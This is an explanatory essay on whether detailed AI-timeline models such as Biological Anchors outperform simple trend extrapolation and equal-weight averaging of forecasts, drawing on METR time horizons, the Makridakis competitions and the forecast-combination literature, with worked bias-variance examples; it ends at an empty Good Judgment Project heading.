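# Do elaborate AI timeline models beat simple extrapolation and averaging?

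## Three ways to forecast when advanced AI arrives

An AI timeline forecasts when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability. Most people ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do almost all the intellectual work humans do. Forecasters estimate when it will arrive by building detailed models of computing power and research, by fitting lines to past progress and extending them, or by pooling many people's judgements. In other fields, simple methods and plain averages have often done as well as elaborate methods, or better, which raises the question of what the elaborate AI models add.

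The choice of method can change the forecast date by decades. In January 2023 the research group Epoch AI reviewed the best-known forecasts of AGI and of "transformative AI", meaning AI with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors model, which starts from the amount of computing that went into natural intelligence, had a median of 2052, or even odds of arrival by that year. Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" model, which rests mostly on how long and how hard researchers have tried without success, had a median after 2100. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong record, had a median of 2043. Epoch AI's staff also differed on which models to trust. When asked to divide their trust among five models, one staff member gave Cotra's 83% and Davidson's 8%, while a colleague gave them 42% and 50%.

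Forecasts still vary widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as the median expert's year for AGI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) puts the full automation of coding, an easier milestone, between November 2027 and January 2030. A government that believes the early dates has to rely on roughly the laws and institutions it already has, while one that believes the late dates has time to build new ones.

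### Models, trends and pooled judgement

In a detailed model, the forecaster splits the question into several quantities, estimates each separately and combines them with equations. In outline, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's model estimates how much computation it would take to train an AGI and how fast the computation available to developers is growing, then calculates when the supply will meet the requirement. Growth in the supply depends on factors such as spending, chip prices and the efficiency of algorithms. Suppose AGI needs a million times as much computation as the largest training run so far. It is then six years away if the supply grows tenfold a year, or ten years away if it grows fourfold. Some later models add a loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. Detailed models are attractive because, unlike with a hunch, a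 critic can change one number and see how the date moves.

In a trend fit, the forecaster fits a simple curve to a single measured series and extends the curve. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and stood at around 110 minutes for leading models such as OpenAI's o3. At that pace, four more doublings would take 28 months and bring the length to about 29 hours. The forecaster does not model chips, money or researchers, and assumes that whatever drove the growth will keep driving it at the same pace.

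Pooled judgement is the average or median of many people's forecasts. The simplest version gives every forecast equal weight. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, when. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen. Assuming it does, experts put a 50% chance on it happening by 2050 and 75% by 2065. On the same assumption, the median year for superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting political events, was 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures by 80% gives an overall chance of about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so it reaches 50% somewhere between those years.

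In practice people mix the methods. Eli Lifland, who helped build the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), got a median of late 2030 for automated coding when he ran the model with his own numbers. He then used his judgement to move his forecast to mid-2032, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a shortage of training data. Members of a forecasting panel may well have read the models before making their forecasts.

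### Milestones that stand in for AGI

Forecasters disagree about dates partly because they define AGI differently. The Forecasting Research Institute defines it as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The forecasting website Metaculus uses a four-part definition that includes robotics. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the Metaculus definition as too strict because it includes robotics, and too lax because it leaves out long projects and original scientific insight. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median year was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. Occupations are bundles of tasks, so the 69-year gap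 is hard to justify, and it suggests that comparing two AGI forecasts is risky without reading the questions.

For this reason the AI Futures Project mostly drops the term and forecasts narrower milestones. An Automated Coder (AC) is an AI good enough at coding that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can do all of AI research and development, including coding, which makes human researchers obsolete. The two differ mainly in "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. An AC may still be mediocre at this, while a SAR must match the company's best human researcher.

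### Measures of progress on the way

Forecasters need something to measure before any of these milestones arrives. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the AI completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a set of over a hundred tasks, largely in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR hires professionals to attempt most of them, runs each AI on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than the time the AI spends on them. An AI with a two-hour horizon usually finishes its successful tasks several times faster than a person would. METR warns that its present tasks cannot give reliable measurements above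 16 hours, and that AI does worse on messy work without clear success criteria.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more ground. Single benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, soon become too easy to separate one good model from another. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this by giving each AI model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assuming that

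score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, the fit can place all of them on one scale, even two that have no test in common. The paper's fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks; the index now draws on 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI fixed the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet stands at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between scores carry meaning. When the index came out, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

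A capability scale lets us separate the effect of better algorithms from that of bigger computers. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Ho and colleagues write capability as C = k log F + b, where F is the computation used in training, k is how much capability rises with log F, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Their central estimates, 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, give about a sixfold fall each year. The uncertainty ranges from no improvement to fiftyfold, largely because they could estimate k from only three families of models.

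Effective compute is the computing power used for training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) multiplies the same two quantities. If a developer trains with four times as much computing power as last year, and its algorithms are three times as efficient, its effective compute has grown twelvefold. This number can't be measured directly. As the longer text of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* points out, "three times as efficient" means reaching the same capability with a third of the computation, which requires a capability measure such as ECI.

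Coding uplift is the factor by which AI help speeds up software engineers. Lifland and colleagues now prefer it to time horizons for predicting when an AC will arrive. Since an uplift of 1 means no help, they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. Daniel Kokotajlo's median guesses are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 when an AC arrives. The uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. However, today's uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic staff reported an average of 4 in an internal survey.

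### Scoring a forecast

The simplest score is point error, the distance between a single predicted number and the outcome. When a quantity grows exponentially, it makes more sense to measure this error as a ratio than as a difference. If the predicted time horizon is four hours and the actual one is eight, the error is one doubling, or seven months of progress at METR's long-run rate.

Most timelines are probability distributions, so forecasters also judge them by their calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and if outcomes fall inside her 80% ranges about 80% of the time. Judging this takes many forecasts. A calibrated forecast can still be unhelpful. A weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day will be calibrated in the long run, but nobody can use her forecasts to tell which days are more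 likely to be wet.

The Brier score rewards both calibration and sharpness. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. These squared differences are averaged over all the questions, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Exaggerating makes the score worse, because if events happen 80% of the time, a forecaster who says 80% will average 0.16 and one who says 99% will average nearly 0.20.

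These scores mean little if the forecaster has already seen the answers. METR fitted a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola to its time horizons from 2019 to March 2025, and the exponential fitted far better. But this is in-sample fit, a match with the data used to make the curve, and it is limited evidence about the future. An S-shaped curve looks like an exponential in its early stretch, and METR notes that small changes in the data would greatly change the estimate of its ceiling. Extra parameters make the problem worse, because a more flexible curve can always get closer to old data points by following their noise.

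An out-of-sample test checks a forecast against data that weren't used to build it. Ho and colleagues fitted the link between their capability scores and time horizons on about 60% of the models, and it explained 85% of the variation among the rest. In a harder test, they extended the capability trend from the start of September 2024 and compared it with the following year's results. They deliberately chose that starting date as the worst case. The forecast was slightly too low, probably because developers had begun to release "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But Ho and colleagues chose their method knowing how the year had gone, so a forecast published in advance would be stronger evidence.

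### What "beats" can mean before AGI exists

We can't yet check most forecasts of when AGI will arrive. A few early ones have failed. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, and he later moved the date to 2040. But the later dates are still open, and most forecasts give a range. In Epoch AI's review, the Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, with a median of 2039. They thought it 90% likely that 2025 would pass without AGI, so we learn almost nothing about their median from the fact that it did.

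So the evidence has to come from intermediate quantities such as benchmark scores, time horizons, computing power and revenue. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts of such quantities with 18 months of actual progress. There are enough of these forecasting questions to test calibration as well as point error. However, it is unclear what level of a measured quantity corresponds to the milestone. Kokotajlo has wondered whether an AC needs an 80% time horizon of one month or of a hundred years. If time horizons double every seven months, they would reach those two thresholds about six years apart, so two people who agree on every future measurement could still disagree by about six years on when an AC will arrive.

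Forecasts can also be useful for conditional questions, which ask what would follow if something else happened. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of how a Democratic election win would change the chances of a stock market crash. For AI, the condition might be a chip shortage. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* treats the growth rate of time horizons as proportional to the growth rate of computing power, so halving the growth of computing power would stretch a seven-month doubling time to fourteen months. A trend line based only on time gives the same forecast with or without the shortage. A detailed model may therefore be useful for conditional questions even if it is no more accurate on ordinary ones, but this advantage is hard to prove because nobody can score a conditional forecast unless the condition is met. The dates that Lifland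 and colleagues give are also conditional, since they assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments slow development down, the arrival of AC after those dates would not show that the forecast was wrong.

Complexity, meaning the number of parts that the forecaster has to estimate, is also easy to confuse with the amount of evidence. A forecast with few parts can have a great deal of evidence behind it. The uplift calculation has three numbers, yet Kokotajlo drew on METR's study, Anthropic's surveys, a private estimate and the opinions of colleagues to set them. The trend line of Ho and colleagues has only a slope and a starting point, but producing the series behind it took over a thousand benchmark scores and some 250 fitted numbers. Conversely, the AI Futures Project says that only some of the parameters in its detailed December 2025 model come from data,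 and that the rest are intuitive guesses. If a detailed model does better than a trend line, the reason may be extra evidence that a simpler formula could have used just as well. Testing whether the complexity itself helps requires giving the same information to a forecast with many parts and a forecast with few.

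## The case for simple methods

Since the 1970s, forecasting researchers have given simple and complex methods the same past data and compared their out-of-sample forecasts. Simple methods have done so well that anyone who offers an elaborate forecast now has to explain why it should beat a simple one.

Makridakis (1995) recalls in *Forecasting accuracy and system complexity* that cheap computing led forecasters in the 1960s to expect bigger models to predict better. Some weather and economic models had up to 50,000 equations. But a 1975 comparison found large economic models no more accurate than small ones, and a 1978 review found them no more accurate than single-equation extrapolations.

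Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, make the case most strongly. They argue that forecasters should start with a simple method, and that anyone who wants to add complexity must prove it reduces error. Simple forecasts are also easier to check for mistakes, bias and fraud. They think complexity stays popular because journals reward it, clients find it reassuring, and analysts can use it to produce whatever answer the client wants. In one experiment they cite, 200 readers with postgraduate degrees rated a research abstract more highly when it contained an irrelevant equation.

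### The Makridakis competitions

In 1979 Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon found that simple methods did well on 111 series of real data. Statisticians replied that this was impossible, according to the University of Nicosia's *M1 competition* page. A single person had run every method in the study, so the sophisticated ones might have done worse because they were applied badly. *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) describes the first Makridakis competition, known as M1, in which experts ran the methods instead. The competition included 24 methods and 1,001 series covering firms, industries, national economies and populations. The organisers held back the last 18 months of each monthly series, the last eight quarters of each quarterly series and the last six years of each yearly series.

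The simplest benchmark was a forecast of no change from the last value. Single exponential smoothing is slightly more complicated, and updates one running estimate:

new forecast = α × latest value + (1 − α) × previous forecast.

The forecaster has to estimate only α, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly older values lose weight. Both methods did best on seasonally adjusted data. The Box–Jenkins method was at the other extreme. An analyst studies the graph and correlations of each series, picks a model from a large family, estimates it and checks the errors for leftover patterns. This took more than an hour per series, so its users forecast a sample of only 111.

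Over all the data in the M-Competition, none of seven leading alternatives, including Box–Jenkins, ranked significantly better than seasonally adjusted exponential smoothing. *Forecasting in social settings* (Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos, 2020) names it as the competition's best method by average percentage error. Green and Armstrong calculate that it and the seasonally adjusted no-change forecast had errors 34% lower on average than those of 16 more complex methods. But only 21 methods forecast all 1,001 series, so the 16 must include some weak ones: moving averages, linear regression and quadratic exponential smoothing, which extends a curve. Everette Gardner ranked these among the worst in Armstrong and Lusk's (1983) collection, *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)*.

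Linear regression did very badly, which is awkward for AI forecasters because a trend fit to AI data is usually a regression line. A regression line gives the oldest observation as much weight as the newest, and its forecast can start well away from the current level. Exponential smoothing did poorly on yearly series because it ignores trends. The best long-range forecasts came from an elaborate system built by Lewandowski, one of the participants. Gardner credits its success to a trend that shrank over time, whereas methods that extended a straight line tended to overshoot.

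Sophisticated methods also did relatively well on national economic data. One had an average error of 11.2% there, against 18.4% on data from individual firms. Makridakis and colleagues suggested that sophistication doesn't help when a series is very noisy, as monthly and company figures tend to be.

The second competition, M2, tested whether inside knowledge would help. It had only 29 series, 23 of them from four companies. But according to the University of Nicosia's *M2 competition* page, the forecasters worked in real time from 1987, could question the companies and use their own judgement, and got feedback after a year. *The M2-competition* (Makridakis et al., 1993) reported that the extra information made little or no difference to accuracy. The statistician Chris Chatfield objected that the forecasters still knew less than a company's own staff would. That is a fair complaint, but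 few people who forecast AI from outside the leading companies have as much access as the M2 forecasters had.

M3 was the largest of the three, with 3,003 series and 24 methods, including a neural network. The best published method was Theta, which amounts to exponential smoothing with a steady drift added. Green and Armstrong estimate that the advantage of simple methods had shrunk to just under 1% by then, and suspect that contestants had learned from the earlier rounds and stopped entering the worst of the complex ones. Their simple group also includes Rule-Based Forecasting, though few people would call its 99 rules simple. *Golden Rule of Forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2015) describes how these rules weight several extrapolations, depending on up to 28 features of the data. Long-range forecasts of yearly data are the part of M1 that most resembles AI timelines, and on M1's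 yearly series this method cut the error six years ahead by 42% compared with an equal-weight average.

Newer methods have also done better on the old data. In their 2020 review, Makridakis and colleagues tested the M1 series with a method that had come second in the later M4 competition, and it beat exponential smoothing on all three measures of error. Box–Jenkins models became competitive once better software chose among them, and neural networks now forecast well when they have very large datasets. So some of the early defeats came from choosing complex models poorly, and others from a shortage of data.

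### Crude rules against experts

The psychologist Robyn Dawes made a similar case about predicting human performance. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he called a linear model "proper" if its weights came from a regression on past cases, and "improper" if they were chosen by a cruder method. To predict students' grades, for instance, a forecaster could put their test scores and earlier marks on a common scale and add them up. Dawes found that sums like this usually predicted better than experts who had the same information. Even random weights usually did, provided that each had the right sign. On new cases the plain sum could also match regression, because weights estimated from a small sample partly reflect chance. The forecaster still needs to know which variables matter and in which direction, but tuning the weights adds little.

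Green and Armstrong describe a more recent example from US presidential elections. Andreas Graefe took nine established forecasting models and weighted the variables within each model equally, which reduced the models' errors by 5%. He then combined all 27 variables in one equally weighted formula, and its error was 48% lower than the typical model's. This formula used more evidence than any of the nine models without estimating any weights.

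The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested political and economic experts in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He compared their forecasts with crude rules, such as predicting that the present situation or the recent direction of change would continue. According to a 2020 review by Makridakis and colleagues, most experts were no more accurate than well-informed lay people or simple extrapolation, and they found it harder to change their minds when new evidence appeared. This counts against unaided judgement more than against models, because Tetlock's formal statistical models did better than both the experts and the crude rules. But it is also a reason to doubt detailed models that consist largely of expert guesses.

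### The review of 97 comparisons

Green and Armstrong tried to collect all the evidence of this kind and found 97 comparisons between simple and complex methods, in 32 papers. The simple method did better or about equally well in 81 of them. In the 25 papers that gave figures, complexity raised the error by 27% on average. However, 62 of the comparisons were between ways of extrapolating a series. Only 23 involved causal models, the type closest to a detailed AI model, and the simple method did better or about equally well in 19 of those.

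The result depends on an unusual definition of simplicity. Green and Armstrong call a forecast simple if the people who use it can understand the method, how it represents existing knowledge, how its parts fit together and how it relates to their decision. The number of variables doesn't matter. Splitting a problem into parts, forecasting each one and recombining them normally counts as simple. Cotra's model might therefore be simple, because a patient reader can follow how its supply of computation grows to meet the requirement.

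In the companion paper, Armstrong and colleagues find that splitting a problem up reduced error by 35% on average in the nine papers that gave figures, so the 27% is not an estimate of the penalty for giving an AI model many parts. Green and Armstrong warn, however, that multiplying the parts together can multiply their errors, and that splitting may not help when there is little data on each part.

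They searched by keyword, followed up references and wrote to researchers, mainly hoping to find conditions under which complex methods forecast better, contrary to their own view. Of the 27 authors they could email, 21 replied. When the article was nearly finished, they asked mailing lists for further studies but rejected most of the suggestions, usually because the senders had taken complexity to mean the number of variables. They judged which methods were complex themselves, but published their ratings. Several of the papers came from a special issue on simplicity that their own article introduced. They call their estimates crude and don't claim to have found every study.

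Neither Green nor Armstrong was neutral. Armstrong had argued against complex economic models since the 1970s, and his 1984 review had reached a similar verdict, by 28 comparisons to 11. Both expected simple methods to win, but by a smaller margin than they did. Armstrong wrote in Wharton Magazine that "violations of Occam's razor", the rule that one should prefer simpler explanations, "have all been harmful", but his review with Green contains 16 comparisons in which the more complex method did better. *Golden Rule of Forecasting* also calls the UN climate panel's methods for forecasting global warming invalid, because Green and Armstrong had judged that the panel broke 72 of 89 forecasting principles. That judgment is about the panel's procedures, not the accuracy of its forecasts.

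The direction of their result is more trustworthy than its size. The M competitions, whose data other researchers could check, also found that complexity often failed to help. But the 27% figure comes from comparing simple methods with complex ones in general, including some bad ones, while a careful forecaster would choose between the best of each.

### Why extra parameters add error

Makridakis reports that a model's fit to past data is a poor predictor of its forecast accuracy. In studies of business and economic series, the correlation between the two was about 0.2 for the first three periods ahead and fell to zero by the twelfth. In the extreme case, a polynomial with as many coefficients as data points fits every point exactly, but its forecasts are still wrong.

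The reason becomes clear if we split the expected error into parts. Suppose that every observation is a true value plus random noise with variance s². For a forecast of a new observation,

expected squared error = bias² + variance + s².

The first two terms describe the forecasts we would get if we redrew the noise in the past data many times and refitted the model each time. Bias is the gap between the average of those forecasts and the true value, and variance measures how widely they scatter around that average. The last term is the noise in the new observation, which no method can predict. An extra parameter tends to reduce bias because the model can take more shapes, but it increases variance because there is one more thing to estimate from the same data.

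Suppose we have ten observations, at x = 1 to 10, and want to forecast the value at x = 15. The average of the x values is 5.5, and their squared distances from it add up to 82.5. The variance of a fitted straight line at x is

s² × [1/10 + (x − 5.5)²/82.5],

which comes to about 1.2 s² at x = 15.

To turn the line into a quadratic, we add a term c × q(x), where q(x) = (x − 5.5)² − 8.25 and c measures the curvature. Subtracting 8.25 makes q uncorrelated with the line over the ten points, so adding the term doesn't change the line's estimates. The squares of q at the ten points add up to 528, so the standard error of c, its typical estimation error, is s/√528, or about 0.044 s. At x = 15, q is 82, so the quadratic term adds 82² × s²/528, or about 12.7 s², which brings the total variance to 13.9 s².

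In return, the quadratic removes any bias that comes from leaving out real curvature. If the true curvature is c, a straight line will be off by 82c on average at x = 15, which adds 82² × c² to its expected squared error. The quadratic is therefore better only if

82² × c² > 82² × s²/528.

The 82s cancel, leaving c² > s²/528. The extra term therefore reduces the expected squared error only if the true curvature is larger in magnitude than the standard error of its estimate. This table gives the expected squared error at x = 15, excluding the noise in the new observation, which is the same for both methods.

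| True curvature, in standard errors | Straight line | Quadratic |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.2 s² | 13.9 s² |
| 0.5 | 4.4 s² | 13.9 s² |
| 1 | 13.9 s² | 13.9 s² |
| 2 | 52.1 s² | 13.9 s² |

The line can gain at most 12.7 s² by leaving out the curvature, but there is no limit to what it can lose. It is also hard to tell which row of the table applies. A curvature of one standard error bends the ten past points by only about 0.9 s between the middle and the ends, which the noise can easily hide, but by x = 15 it shifts the true value by 3.6 s. Even with no curvature, normally distributed noise produces an estimate more than one standard error from zero about a third of the time.

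Makridakis also warns that the underlying pattern may change. Measured back from the mid-1990s, inflation-adjusted copper prices had fallen over about two years, stayed flat over 14 years, risen over roughly 45 years and fallen over nearly two centuries. He argues that such changes explain why simple models so often beat large ones on new data. The changes also make forecasters overconfident. In one set of tests, ranges that should have missed only 5% of outcomes missed 17% one period ahead and 26% six periods ahead. Straight-line extrapolation has this problem too, since somebody has to decide where the line starts.

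### What the argument predicts for AI

On this argument, forecasters of AI timelines should favour models with few parameters, because they have few data points and the target is often far away. METR's time-horizon series starts only in 2019, while many forecasts of AGI concern the 2040s or later. In the example above, moving the target from x = 15 to x = 30 raises the variance to 7.4 s² for the line and 671 s² for the quadratic. On a logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth is a straight line and accelerating growth curves upwards. So a forecaster who estimates the acceleration from a few points should usually do worse than one who assumes there is none, unless the acceleration is large.

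The argument is weaker when a parameter comes from outside the short series. A detailed model may estimate the growth of spending or computing power quite precisely from separate records. The effect is still worth including only if it is probably larger than the error in its estimate. A guessed parameter also has an error, even though no regression was used to estimate it. The hardest case is AI speeding up AI research. This could change the trend sharply, but if the effect is only just beginning, the past data contain little evidence of it, and forecasters must either guess its size or leave it out.

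With 20 equally spaced points instead of ten, and the same noise, the standard error of the curvature is about a sixth as large. The case for assuming a straight line should therefore weaken with each year of measurements, unless the measurements keep falling on one.

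## The case for averaging forecasts

Anyone with several forecasts of the same quantity can combine them by estimating how much weight each deserves, or by weighting them equally, which requires no estimation. Economists have compared these approaches for over fifty years, and equal weights have done surprisingly well.

Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, traces the idea of combining estimates back to Laplace, who derived a formula for combining two estimates in 1818 but thought it unusable without knowing how their errors were distributed. Modern work began in 1969, when John Bates and Clive Granger combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, using past errors to choose the weights. They reported in *The Combination of Forecasts* that the result could have a lower mean squared error than either set alone. Wallis (2011) notes in *Combining Forecasts* that adding a worse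 forecast can, perhaps surprisingly, improve a better one. This works because the two make different mistakes, which partly cancel.

Clemen reviewed more than 200 publications on combining forecasts and found almost unanimous agreement that it improves accuracy, whether the forecasts come from statistical models or from people. In many studies a simple average was the most accurate method or close to it, and complicated weights did not generally do well. In the M1 competition the organisers tried two ways of combining methods, and the simple average was the more accurate. *Averages of Forecasts*, a follow-up by Makridakis and Robert Winkler, found that as an average included more methods, it became more accurate and the choice of methods mattered less.

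Stock and Watson (2004) named the forecast combination puzzle in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*. They used data from 1959 to 1999, with up to 73 predictors per country. Forecasts from single predictors were unstable across countries and over time, and on average they did worse than a benchmark that predicted growth from its own past values. Yet combinations of these poor forecasts often beat the benchmark. The most successful combinations, such as the plain mean, depended least on how well each predictor had done recently.

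Clemen also describes an objection to averaging that matters for AI timelines. If several models each contain useful information, it should be possible to build one model that uses all of it, so averaging suggests that nobody knows how to build that model. He accepts this in principle, but cites Armstrong's 1984 review as a reason to doubt that the single model would forecast better.

### The best weight and the cost of estimating it

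Suppose that two forecasts are unbiased, so their errors average zero. The errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ. If the first forecast gets weight w and the second gets 1 − w, the error of the combination is w times the first error plus 1 − w times the second. Its variance is

V(w) = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the weight with the smallest variance:

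w* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / D, where D = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂.

D is the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. Because V is a quadratic in w, we can also write it as

V(w) = V(w*) + D(w − w*)².

With standard deviations of 1 and 1.2 and a correlation of 0.5, D is 1.24 and the optimal weight on the better forecast is 0.84/1.24, or 0.68. The variance is 1 for the better forecast alone, 0.910 with equal weights, and 0.871 with the optimal weight. Equal weighting therefore gives most of the improvement, and choosing the optimal weight reduces the variance by only another 0.039.

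In practice the forecaster has to estimate the weight from past errors. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, show what this costs. In the simplest case, the estimated weight is right on average and its error is unrelated to the forecasts. If its standard deviation is τ, estimation adds Dτ² to the variance. Equal weights add D(0.5 − w*)², because they miss the optimum by a fixed amount. Estimation therefore loses when

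τ > |w* − 0.5|,

which in our example means a standard deviation above about 0.18. In general, a forecaster should estimate the weight only if her typical error would be smaller than the distance from the optimal weight to one half. The reality is usually worse than this, because people tend to estimate the weights from the same data as the forecasts. Claeskens and colleagues show that the combination can then be biased even if each forecast is unbiased.

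According to a formula in Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, under conditions that favour estimation, estimating weights for m forecasts from T past outcomes adds error of about (m − 1)/T times the variance of the optimal combination. By this formula, the added error with two forecasts falls below the possible gain of 0.039 only after about 22 outcomes. With ten forecasts and the same proportional gain, it would take about 200. Any weights for AGI forecasts have to come from forecasters' records on other questions.

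### Why the puzzle has lasted

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attributed the puzzle to errors in estimated weights, based on simulations and a reanalysis of some of Stock and Watson's results. They also supported a popular compromise: estimate how accurate each forecast is, but ignore the correlation between them. In the example above, this gives the better forecast a weight of 0.59 and the combined forecast an error variance of 0.880. The forecaster gets most of the possible gain without having to estimate the correlation.

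This explanation works only if the possible gain is small. Elliott and Liao checked this with the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of economists that began in 1968. They tested all 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had predicted economic growth in more than 40 of the same periods. Weights fitted to past forecasts were always more accurate than the plain average on the data used to fit them, but on new data the plain average was more accurate in about half the groups. An earlier version of the work, Elliott's *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts* (2011), included track records as short as 15 forecasts, and the average was more accurate in more than half of its 9,015 groups. The forecasters were about equally accurate and their errors were positively correlated, so unequal weights could improve little on the average.

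Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) offer a more sceptical explanation in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*. They argue that the usual statistical tests have low power, so they often miss real differences. In one simulation the optimal weight was 0.25, so equal weights were wrong. Yet the test rejected equal weights less than half the time at every sample size below 1,000 observations, with half of each sample set aside for evaluation. They trace the problem to the standard practice of estimating the models first and the weights afterwards. The puzzle disappeared when they estimated everything together in a forecast of daily stock returns.

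So when a study finds no significant difference between two sets of weights, we shouldn't conclude that they are equally good. But this is little help to a forecaster with a short track record. If it takes a thousand observations to show that some weights are better, she has little reason to trust weights she estimated from thirty. She also can't estimate the models and weights together if she is combining forecasts from people.

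Equal weights can also do worse than the better forecast alone. With a correlation of 0.5, this happens once the worse forecaster's typical error is more than about 1.3 times the better one's, and a higher correlation lowers that threshold. If we raise the correlation in the example to 0.9, equal weights give a variance of 1.15, compared with 1 for the better forecast. The optimal weight on the worse forecast becomes −0.29. The best combination subtracts part of that forecast because it mostly repeats the better forecast's mistakes and adds others.

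Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, think that some of the confusion comes from mixing up two aims. One is to find the best forecast when it is much better than the others, and the other is to beat all of them by combining their information. They suggest treating the simple average as one more candidate and using the data to choose among the candidates. Elliott and Liao find that the best approach, where the possible gain from unequal weights is large, is to drop some of the forecasts and average the rest. Even so, *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, says that forecasters still have little guidance on solving the puzzle.

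### What averaging can't remove

The arithmetic so far assumes that forecasts are unbiased. Suppose instead that n forecasters share a bias b, and that each also has a random error with standard deviation s. Any two of these random errors have correlation r. Averaging leaves the bias alone. The random part of the average has a variance made up of n individual variances, each s², and n(n − 1) covariances, each rs², all divided by n². This gives

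expected squared error = b² + s²[r + (1 − r)/n].

As n grows, (1 − r)/n approaches zero, but b² + rs² remains no matter how many people's forecasts are averaged. The table shows the typical error, which is the square root of the formula, when each person's random error is ten years.

| Forecasters | Independent errors, no bias | Correlation 0.5, no bias | Correlation 0.5, five-year bias |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
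| 1 | 10.0 years | 10.0 years | 11.2 years |
| 5 | 4.5 years | 7.7 years | 9.2 years |
| 10 | 3.2 years | 7.4 years | 8.9 years |
| 100 | 1.0 year | 7.1 years | 8.7 years |

If forecasters' errors are independent, the average of a hundred forecasts is ten times as accurate as a single forecast. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging even an infinite number of forecasts is only as accurate as averaging two independent ones.

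*On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) derives the same formula without the bias term and fits it to the Survey of Professional Forecasters. For forecasts one quarter ahead, it estimates that the correlation between forecasters' errors is 0.80 for economic growth and 0.58 for inflation. Averaging five economists' forecasts reduced the mean squared error of a single forecast by 16% for growth and 34% for inflation. Averaging fifteen instead of five increased those reductions by only three to six percentage points. The paper concludes that five to ten representative forecasters provide most of the benefit. Older studies in Clemen's review reached similar conclusions. One recommended between six and twenty forecasters, and another found that most of the improvement came from the first two or three.

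Shared errors also make a panel look more accurate than it is, because disagreement among forecasters reflects only the errors they don't share. In the last column of the table, the standard deviation among the hundred forecasts would be about seven years. Someone who treated them as independent would calculate that their average was accurate to within about 0.7 years, but its typical error is 8.7 years. If the correlation rose to 0.8, the forecasts would be closer together but their average would be less accurate.

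Forecasters' errors about AI timelines could easily be highly correlated. Forecasters see the same benchmark results and read the same reports, and if they all misjudge how hard the remaining problems are, asking more of them won't help. Adding people who use different evidence would be more useful, even if they are somewhat less accurate individually.

### The Good Judgment Project

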